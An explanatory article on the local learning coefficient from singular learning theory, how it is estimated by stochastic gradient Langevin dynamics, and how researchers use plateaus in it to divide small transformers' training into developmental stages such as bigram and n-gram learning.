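# Developmental stages in small transformers found by estimating the local learning coefficient

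## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated for a transformer?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number defined for a particular setting of a neural network's weights. It measures how fast the volume of nearby settings with almost as low a loss shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss is reduced. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from 2001 onwards for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions.

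Some researchers use the LLC to divide the training of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, into stages. They estimate it at many points in training, plot the estimates, and place the boundaries between stages where the curve levels off. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found five stages in a language model with about 3 million weights, and five in a smaller transformer that solves regression problems. Much of the method's appeal is that researchers don't need to know in advance what the network will learn. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, hoped it would help people notice sudden, unwanted changes in a model's values or capabilities during training. Others have since applied the estimator to far larger networks. *Bridging Singular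 Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists work on Pythia, a family of open language models, at up to 6.9 billion weights, and on a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers.

### Weights, transformers and in-context learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how badly the function predicts its data. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Researchers who want to study the run afterwards save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints.

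A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to that position's vector. Most transformers alternate attention with small ordinary networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. Layer normalization usually comes before each of these components. It rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias.

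After training, a transformer can still improve its predictions within a single input by using information from earlier in that input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a news story has already mentioned an unusual surname twice, a language model can complete it from the first syllable the third time, even if the name hardly occurred in the training data. In-context learning shows up as a lower average loss late in the input than early in it.

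### The definition by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a network's loss is. The loss is degenerate along directions in weight space where it doesn't change, or changes more slowly than the square of the distance moved. Large regions of weight space are redundant in this way. For example, a network with two weights in a row turns an input x into w₁·w₂·x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so a whole curve of settings has the same loss.

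Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss, meaning the average loss over all the data the network could meet, and draw a small ball around w* in which no setting does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the local multiplicity, often 1. Watanabe discovered the law for whole parameter spaces, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Under the technical conditions of the theory, λ is a positive rational number. If the ball contains several equally good minima, the most degenerate one determines λ.

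When m = 1, multiplying the tolerance ε by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to locate the acceptable region each time the tolerance halves. If the LLC is 100, each halving shrinks the region's volume by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

A few losses are simple enough to compute the LLC by hand. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so the LLC is 1.

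With fourth powers in place of squares, the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which stays below ε while each weight is within about ε^(1/4) of zero. The area therefore scales as ε^(1/4) × ε^(1/4) = ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. This loss is flatter near its minimum than the quadratic one, so ε has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the area.

If we add a third weight to the earlier example, w₁² + w₂², and the loss does not depend on it, the low-loss region becomes a thin cylinder. Its cross-section is the disc of area πε, and it extends along the third axis as far as the ball allows. That length stays the same as ε shrinks, so the volume is still proportional to ε and the LLC is still 1, meaning the unused weight contributes 0.

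The same argument covers any sum of separate even powers, where a weight that enters as w^p contributes 1/p. So w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Two quadratic weights and an unused one also give an LLC of 1, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by the LLC alone.

Networks contain many products of weights, which can give low-loss regions more complicated shapes. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. The wider arm has a width of about ε^(1/4) and makes up most of the area, so the LLC is 1/4. If the correct output of the two-weight network above is always zero, its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², and both arms have a width of about ε^(1/2). Because both widths scale the same way, the volume law includes a logarithm. The area near the origin scales as ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

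### Half an effective parameter count

Each quadratic weight contributes 1/2, because it can move a distance proportional to √ε when the loss is allowed to rise by ε. A network with d weights and no degeneracy has an LLC of d/2, the maximum. Twice the LLC is the number of ordinary quadratic weights that would give the same rate of shrinkage, so people describe the LLC as half an effective parameter count. That count need not correspond to any identifiable set of weights. A LessWrong post, *the hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, narrows the range by showing that if the loss curves quadratically in d₁ independent directions, the LLC is at least d₁/2, and each of the remaining d − d₁ directions can add at most 1/4.

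The theoretical LLC depends on whether the loss curves quadratically in a direction, but not on how sharply it curves. For a loss of a·w₁² + b·w₂², the region with loss below ε is an ellipse of area πε/√(ab). Raising a from 1 to 100 makes that area ten times smaller for every ε, but halving ε still halves it. The curvature therefore affects the constant c but not the exponent. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley. This insensitivity to sharpness also distinguishes the LLC from measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Lau and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove more generally that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w*, because such a change alters volumes by a bounded factor. Two parameterizations of essentially the same network therefore have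 the same LLC.

The LLC, which the literature calls a measure of complexity, depends on how a given architecture represents a function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w that blends a simple function f₁ (the identity, say) with a complicated one f₂ (a random lookup table) as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. The LLC is 1/2 at the setting that gives the identity and 1/16 at the setting that gives the lookup table. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat around it. A high LLC means that the architecture needs precisely set weights to implement the function. It doesn't directly measure how hard the function would be to describe in some other language.

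### The two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the measure to two models, both small enough to examine at many moments of training.

| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Layers | 2, attention only | 2, attention and MLP |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Vector length at each position | 256 | 64 |
| Length of an input | 1,024 tokens | 8 examples |
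| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per step | 100 | 256 |
| Saved checkpoints | 5,000 | 190 |

The language model predicts the next token and was trained on about 5 billion tokens from a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and the overall loss is the average over positions. A model that gave equal probability to all 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 8.5. The vocabulary was cut down from the roughly 50,000 tokens used by OpenAI's GPT-2 to keep the model small. Even so, most of the weights are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and only about 527,000 are in the two attention layers.

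Hoogland and colleagues chose an architecture without MLPs because they wanted a model in which they already knew some of what to look for. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues at Anthropic had previously analysed two-layer attention-only transformers and found recognisable mechanisms for in-context learning in them.

The regression transformer is trained entirely on in-context linear regression. A task is a list of four numbers, t, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. An example is a random four-dimensional input x and an answer y, which is the dot product of t and x plus noise with variance 0.125. The model receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on up to x₈, with each x and each y as a separate token, and predicts every y from the tokens before it. The loss is the squared error averaged over the eight predictions. Every training sequence has a new task, so the model can't rely on memorising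 past tasks and has to work out t from the examples in the sequence.

The model makes its first prediction before seeing any answered examples. Its best guess is zero, because the tasks average to zero, and the expected squared error is 4.125. By the last prediction it has seen seven answered examples, and four would be enough to determine the four unknowns exactly if there were no noise. The problem follows a setting that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its optimal method is known, so researchers can compare the transformer with it, which they can't do for English text.

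The language model's optimizer, AdamW, applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. The regression transformer used Adam without weight decay, so any shrinking of its weights must have another cause.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless in 51,717 dimensions, let alone in 3 million. Lau and colleagues proposed sampling instead. Jostle the weights at random around the checkpoint, in a way that favours low loss, and see how much worse the network gets on average. In a highly degenerate neighbourhood the jostled weights easily land on settings nearly as good as the original, and the loss rises little. The estimator is

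λ̂(w*) = nβ · (mean loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples and β is an inverse temperature. They always appear multiplied together, so nβ acts as a single setting, and a larger value makes the sampler insist more strongly on low loss. The sampled weights w should follow a probability distribution proportional to

exp( −nβ · ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

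where ℓₙ is the loss on the data and γ, the localization strength, sets how firmly the sampler is tied to the checkpoint.

Lau and colleagues derive the estimator from Watanabe's free energy formula, in which the LLC multiplies log n, but the volume law gives a shorter derivation. If we ignore γ and set m = 1, the volume with loss within e of the minimum grows as e^λ, so the density of volume at excess loss e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The sampler weights this density by exp(−nβe), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

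Hoogland and colleagues follow Lau and colleagues and draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This is ordinary gradient training with added noise and a term that pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint.

1. Set the sampler's weights w equal to the checkpoint w*.
2. Draw a small batch of data, and compute the loss and its gradient at the current w.
3. Record the loss.
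4. Change the weights by Δw = −(ε/2) · (nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in every coordinate.
5. Return to step 2 until the chain has run its set length.
6. Discard the early losses if the chain needed time to settle, then average the rest, over several independent chains.
7. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by nβ.

In step 4, ε is the step size, not the tolerance in the volume law. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise moves them randomly. According to Hoogland and van Wingerden, the weights therefore move freely along low-loss directions and return quickly from high-loss ones.

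The update equation in Hoogland and colleagues' appendix lacks the minus sign and has γ/2 where γ belongs. Implemented as printed, it would move the weights up the loss gradient and away from the checkpoint, and the chain would never settle. Lau and colleagues' earlier paper gives the correct form. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates, so the error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the code.

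For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 66.7. If the sampled weights have an average loss 1.5 above the checkpoint's, the estimated LLC is 66.7 × 1.5, or about 100, which is equivalent to about 200 ordinary quadratic weights out of 51,717. A gap of 1.5 is large on this task, where always answering zero gives a loss of only 4.125. The theoretical LLC describes the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, whereas the sampler in this example visits weights at which the network has lost a good part of what it learned.

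The tether also affects the estimate. For a single quadratic direction with curvature h (a loss of ½h times the squared distance), the estimator returns ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to ½ only when nβh is much larger than γ. At the regression settings, with γ = 13.3, a direction contributes less than ¼ once its curvature drops below about 0.2. For the language model, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, that threshold is about 4.6. The estimated LLC therefore depends on the size of the curvature, although the theoretical LLC does not, and the estimate can change because directions become sharper or flatter even if the exponent stays the same.

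The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, and for a loss that is the negative log-likelihood of independent observations. A checkpoint from the middle of training is generally not at a minimum, and a transformer's loss averages over overlapping stretches of the same sequence, which are not independent. Hoogland and colleagues use the estimator anyway, citing earlier work in which it behaved well throughout training and their own finding that a strong enough γ keeps the estimates stable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) similarly treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model. This gives a reason for taking the measurement at any checkpoint, but it does not make the result the theoretical LLC.

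Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. These are the most realistic networks whose exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates followed the known values in networks of up to 100 million weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. On a small nonlinear network, the two agreed closely for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. Nobody has exact values for a transformer. In such cases, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates with one another under fixed settings, and a curve over one training run does this.

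Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model in about 6 hours on one A100 GPU, but estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took around 200 hours on the same type of GPU.

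## Why are stages cut at plateaus in the estimate?

Hoogland and colleagues cut the LLC curve at the points where it levels off, a choice based on singular learning theory. In that theory, a Bayesian learner can move abruptly from one kind of solution to another as it receives more data, and the LLC changes with each move. If ordinary training works in a similar way, a flat point in the curve marks a pause between two moves. That similarity is a hypothesis, because the theory covers only Bayesian learning.

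### The free energy formula

Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the settings, and multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−n·ℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ(w) is the average loss on n data samples. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior. As n grows, settings with a high loss become improbable very quickly.

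The posterior probability of a whole region of weight space depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much of the region has a loss nearly that low. The free energy of a region W combines the two:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n·ℓₙ(w)) · φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W

Here φ is the prior and log is the natural logarithm. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, and a difference of 1 in free energy is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives the value for large n:

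F ≈ n·ℓₙ(w*) + λ log n

where w* is the best setting in the region and λ is its LLC. The terms left out grow more slowly than log n or stay constant.

The λ log n term follows from the volume law, much as the estimator did. Here ℓ is the loss at w* and e is the excess loss above ℓ. We weight the density of volume, e^(λ−1), by exp(−n(ℓ + e)) and integrate over e, which gives a constant times exp(−nℓ) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is nℓ + λ log n, plus a constant.

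The first term is proportional to n and the second only to log n, so loss matters more relative to the LLC as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50.

| Samples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,361 |
| 31,000 | 15,707 | 15,707 |
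| 100,000 | 50,230 | 49,576 |

At 10,000 samples the simple solution has the lower free energy, so the posterior concentrates on it even though it is less accurate. At 100,000 samples the posterior concentrates on the complex solution instead. The two free energies are equal when 0.01·n = 30 log n, or n/log n = 3,000, which gives n of about 31,000. In general, the posterior switches where n/log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss.

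The switch is also abrupt. Near 31,000 samples, every 111 further samples multiply the odds in favour of the complex solution by about 2.7. The odds therefore go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 in favour of the complex one within about 1,000 samples.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is favored by a growing margin as n increases. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this as the theory's version of the slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions.

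### A precedent in small autoencoders

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder small enough to check the formula. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. This one has six inputs, of which just one is nonzero at a time, and a middle layer of two dimensions, so it represents each input as an arrow in the plane.

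Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular arrangements of the arrows are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth input has no arrow. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have arrows. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC is 1.5 higher in the 6-gon because it fixes three weights that the 5-gon leaves free, and each adds 1/2. These weights are the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias.

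With these values, the two main terms of the formula give a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues also allowed for the prior, which makes the 6-gon's larger weights less probable, and predicted 601. They then sampled the posterior directly, with ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 samples. Including the prior brought the prediction close to this result because the two-term formula holds for large n, and the terms it leaves out still matter at a few hundred samples.

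The same arrangements appeared in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training on small batches. The loss stayed on a plateau while the arrows kept one arrangement, then dropped suddenly as they moved into another, for example from a square to a pentagon. The estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop, so Chen and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases".

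Chen and colleagues started these runs close to poor four-arrow arrangements to make transitions easier to observe, so the runs are not typical of training from a random start. Even so, only seven of the 30 random seeds used for further examples in an appendix produced a transition. The estimated LLC was negative for the most degenerate arrangements, which is impossible for a true LLC, but the estimates still put the arrangements in the right order.

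Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis based on the match between the two kinds of learning. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw in training and were inconclusive for two, which would occur at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable. The converse is false, since they never saw the posterior's clearest move, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, in training.

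### Training is not Bayesian inference

The posterior assigns probability to every setting of the weights, so its probability can shift between distant regions when n passes a critical value. Training moves a single setting in small steps, so it may never reach a better solution that is far away or behind a barrier of high loss. Chen and colleagues give this as a possible reason why a Bayesian transition might not occur in training.

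The number of training steps also isn't the n in the formula, which counts samples. In the autoencoder experiments, n stayed at 1,000 throughout training, yet the network went through several transitions, so a growing dataset cannot have set their timing.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how attention heads that copy tokens emerge, describes how training without noise until the weights stop moving can lead to a different solution than finding the posterior at a given noise level and then shrinking the noise to zero. Training without noise can get stuck where even a tiny amount of noise would eventually free it.

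Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to close the gap in *Almost Bayesian* by modelling the late part of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores. They derive that SGD should settle into a version of the posterior adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on a toy classification task and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but the two distributions agreed almost exactly after the correction. However, they chose the correction's length scale based on how well the theory fitted the SGD solutions, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

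Their theory also assumes large batches and a network that has nearly settled, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Hoogland and colleagues trained both of their transformers with a version of Adam, and most of the stages fall in periods when the network is still changing, so the result offers little direct support for cutting stages at plateaus.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a more rigorous analysis of noisy gradient descent on a fixed dataset, in the limit of a very small learning rate, starting where the loss is already zero. The noise moves the weights among zero-loss settings, and Larsson's analysis indicates that they drift towards settings with lower LLCs. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on a cross. A point that starts on the arm with an LLC of 1/2 wanders until it reaches the centre, then moves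 onto the arm with an LLC of 1/4 and stays there.

Larsson derives what the limiting motion should be but does not prove that the process converges to it. The drift is towards lower LLCs at constant loss, whereas the free energy argument for stages mostly concerns moves to higher LLCs and lower loss. His result therefore gives a reason why training might simplify a network it has already fitted, but it does not predict when a network will move to a more complex solution.

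In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the theory but explicitly decline to equate the sample size n with training time. They study grokking on a fixed dataset, where a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later. In their account, the LLC determines which of two solutions with near-zero loss the posterior would favour, and the optimizer's dynamics determine when the network moves from one to the other. They calculate the LLC from formulas for a simple type of network and study the timing of the move by experiment.

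In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way around the gap, which is to treat training as if it were Bayesian learning, derive a prediction, and test it on a real network. They predicted that the influence of one training example on the loss for another should peak during a transition, because the posterior is then split between two solutions and a small change in the data can shift it toward one of them. In a small linear network that learned to tell plants from animals, then birds from mammals, influence peaked when the network started to learn each new distinction. Retraining the network without one of the examples gave a similar pattern.

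Successful predictions of this kind make the analogy between training and the posterior more credible, but they don't establish how the two are related. Researchers take the same approach when they cut the LLC curve at its plateaus. They use the theory to decide where to look for boundaries, then examine the network on either side to determine whether those boundaries are meaningful.

### The cutting procedure

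Hoogland and colleagues looked for brief moments when the posterior would be stably concentrated around one solution. They expected these moments to separate the changes in a transformer, even though the changes would be more gradual than in an autoencoder.

1. Estimate the LLC at checkpoints throughout training.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This is a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through noisy points.
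3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
5. Place a boundary also where the absolute value of the slope has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

Step 4 finds the peaks and troughs of the curve. Step 5 finds places where the curve rises, slows down, and rises again without becoming completely flat. Marking every point with a small enough slope would turn a row of neighbouring checkpoints into boundaries, so step 5 marks only the flattest point in each row.

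Hoogland and colleagues use the logarithm of the training step because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. The slope with respect to the logarithm equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the training step number. A rise of 1 per 1,000 training steps therefore counts as a slope of 1 at training step 1,000 and 50 at training step 50,000. Both slopes give the same peaks and troughs for a given smooth curve, but the boundaries found in step 5 of the method can move, appear or disappear depending on which slope is used.

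The stage boundaries depend on the chosen settings, but once those are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement. It divides the language model's training into five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |

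It also gives five for the regression transformer.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

The stages differ greatly in length. LM1 takes up less than 2% of the language model's training steps but accounts for just over half of the total fall in loss. In the regression transformer, more than 80% of the fall in loss happens during LR2.

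Four of the eight boundaries between stages are peaks or troughs in the estimate. In the language model, the estimate turns downwards at step 6,500 and upwards at 8,500. In the regression transformer, it turns downwards at step 40,000 and upwards at 320,000. At the other four boundaries, steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model and 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression transformer, the estimate only slows and then continues in the same direction. Whether these four count as boundaries depends on the tolerance for how flat a plateau must be.

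In seven of the ten stages, the loss falls while the estimated LLC rises, as in the worked example. In the other three (LM3, LR3 and LR4), the loss and the estimated LLC both fall, which the trade-off between accuracy and complexity doesn't predict.

The tables also show that the formula, used with these estimates, can't predict when a stage will start. Between the end of LM1 and the end of LM2, the estimated LLC rises by 22.5 and the loss falls by 1.22. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a switch at n/log n of about 18, or roughly 80 samples. If a sample is one training sequence, the language model had already seen 90,000 of them by the end of LM1. The same calculation for LR2 gives about 400 sequences, but the regression transformer had seen 256,000 before that stage began. The mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because the estimated LLC can differ a lot from the theoretical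 one.

### Phases and stages

In the autoencoder study, Chen and colleagues focus on the flat stretches. They call each one a phase, during which the network keeps the same solution, and the changes between phases are short. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses "phase" in the same way for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error from rewards.

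Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the highest expected reward it could achieve. They prove a free energy formula for regret under conditions that hold, for example, when actions have fully predictable results and the network can represent an optimal strategy. The rule for the critical amount of data stays the same, with regret in place of loss. To compare this with training, they suggest taking n to be the number of episodes the agent has experienced so far, but they note that the exact relation between the posterior and SGD is unknown.

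Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to look for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. In the first phase, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In the second, it reliably heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way. In the third, it goes straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs with the same settings, the estimated LLC averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose quickly at each transition. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's behaviour alone, so the steps in the LLC are separate evidence that something in the network changed.

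Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau as a boundary and a stage as the change between two plateaus. The stage LM2, for example, lasts 5,600 steps, during which the estimate rises by 22.5. In the other two studies' terms, all of LM2 would be a transition, and the phases would be only the moments before and after it. Hoogland and colleagues contrast their approach with bifurcation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sudden changes in dynamical systems, which concentrates on degeneracy at the boundaries.

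In the autoencoder, researchers can look at the weights during a flat stretch, find a pentagon, and compare its loss and LLC with exact values. Nobody has a corresponding list of solutions for the transformers, or has shown that the network is near a critical point at step 900 or 6,500. The language model's loss also doesn't visibly level off at its stage boundaries, though the regression transformer's boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clear in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues therefore describe each stage by what the network gains or loses between its start and end.

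The two conventions can also divide the same run differently. In every run of the grid experiment, the estimated LLC gradually fell during the third phase while the agent's behaviour stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues count this as one phase because the agent keeps the same strategy. The plateau procedure is based only on the LLC curve, so the decline could count as a separate stage.

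## What does the small language model learn before induction heads form?

Before induction heads form, the language model mainly learns which short sequences of tokens are common in its training text. In the first stage, LM1 (steps 0 to 900), it learns which tokens tend to follow each token. In the second, LM2 (steps 900 to 6,500), it starts to use several preceding tokens and their order. Induction heads are attention heads that rely instead on the input itself, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

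### Bigrams and n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, so a bigram is two consecutive tokens. A model that predicts from bigram statistics uses only the current token, and gives each possible next token a probability equal to the fraction of the time it followed the current token in the training text.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions at the start and end of stages LM1 and LM2 and highlighted the tokens whose predictions changed most. During LM1, the model got better at completing pairs such as "te/ll", "ab/out", "des/ire" and "strugg/le", where slashes separate tokens. During LM2, it got better at longer sequences such as "L/in/ux", "P/y/th/on", "h/on/or/able" and "dat/ab/ase".

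All of these are single words. With a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, many ordinary words are split into several tokens, so much of what the model learns at this point is spelling. Bigrams are enough for "tell" but not for "Linux", because many tokens can follow "in" and the model must also use the "L" before it. Hoogland and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations. Their systematic evidence comes from three measurements they tracked throughout training.

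### LM1 and the bigram score

The bigram score measures how far the model's predictions are from bigram statistics. Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams in the training data, then calculated the following at 5,000 fixed positions in sample texts and took the average:

B = −Σ q(t′|t) · log p(t′)

Here t is the current token, q(t′|t) is the fraction of t's occurrences that are followed by t′, and p(t′) is the probability the model gives to t′ after reading the text through t. The sum runs over all 5,000 tokens. The score is lowest when p equals q, but it still isn't zero, because the current token alone doesn't determine the next one.

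The score reached its minimum around step 900, at the boundary between LM1 and LM2, when it was only 0.3 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm) above the best achievable value. This gap means that, for tokens drawn from the bigram distribution, the model's probabilities were typically about 26% lower than the correct ones.

A transformer can learn bigrams without using attention. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no attention layers, which converts the current token to a vector and that vector directly into a prediction. Such a model can at best approximate the bigram statistics. Transformers with attention layers also contain this direct path. In the two-layer model, it consists mainly of two tables with 1.28 million weights each, which have to approximate a bigram table with 25 million entries.

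The bigram score compares outputs, so it can't show whether the model uses this path. Its minimum also doesn't show that the model has finished learning bigrams, because the score gets worse when the model starts to use more context. For example, suppose that A and B each follow a certain token half the time. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has a bigram score of 0.69 at that token, the lowest possible. A second model uses earlier words to predict which one comes next, and gives the correct token a probability of 0.9. Its average bigram score is worse, at 1.20, but its loss on the actual text is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the first model.

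The model's predictions are therefore most like those of a bigram table at the minimum. The model can keep its knowledge of bigrams afterwards, and there is evidence that larger models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that predictions correlate more strongly with longer n-grams as training continues, yet the models still give too much probability to words that are common overall. It also cites earlier work in which the parts of a transformer that handle bigrams persisted throughout training, though they became less effective and less distinct.

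### LM2: positions and longer sequences

A language model can better predict sequences such as "L/in/ux" when it can identify the token immediately before the current one. Attention doesn't provide this automatically, because a head weights tokens by comparing vectors. The model therefore has a positional embedding, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in the input. In this architecture, the position vectors affect only the attention weights, not the direct path from the current token to the prediction.

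Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these position vectors by setting them all to zero during evaluation and measuring the loss at 13 positions, from the 1st to the 1,000th. During LM1, this made almost no difference at any position. From the start of LM2, the loss was higher without the vectors, and the gap grew.

This test changes the model instead of only observing it, so it is direct evidence that the model had come to depend on positional information, though it doesn't show what the model used that information for. The size of the increase in loss is also hard to interpret, because the attention heads were never trained with all-zero position vectors, and some of the increase may come from that unfamiliar input.

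The position vectors had started to change before the model measurably depended on them. At step 400, the direction in which they varied most accounted for less than 3% of their total variance. That share rose to more than a third by step 800, still within LM1, and to 94.2% by step 6,400. A random walk would give about 61%, so the vectors had come to lie close to a line, possibly a curved one. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this arrangement would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, which it would need to do to learn n-grams.

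The third measurement, the n-gram score, tests whether the model has learned particular common sequences of tokens. To find such sequences, Hoogland and colleagues split each token in the full GPT-2 vocabulary into tokens from the model's smaller vocabulary. The GPT-2 token "Linux", for example, becomes a sequence of three tokens. The GPT-2 vocabulary was built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs, so sequences that come from its earlier entries tend to be common. For each length n, the researchers kept the first 1,000 sequences.

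The model sees each n-gram on its own, after a token that marks the beginning of a text, and has to predict the last token. The score is a ratio:

n-gram score = (average loss at position n in ordinary text) / (average loss on the last token of the common n-grams)

If the loss is 5.0 on ordinary text and 2.5 on the n-grams, the score is 2. This ratio is meant to separate knowledge of these sequences from a general improvement in using context. The scores for n = 3 and n = 4 rose sharply during LM2, so the model improved much more on common three- and four-token sequences than on ordinary text at the same positions.

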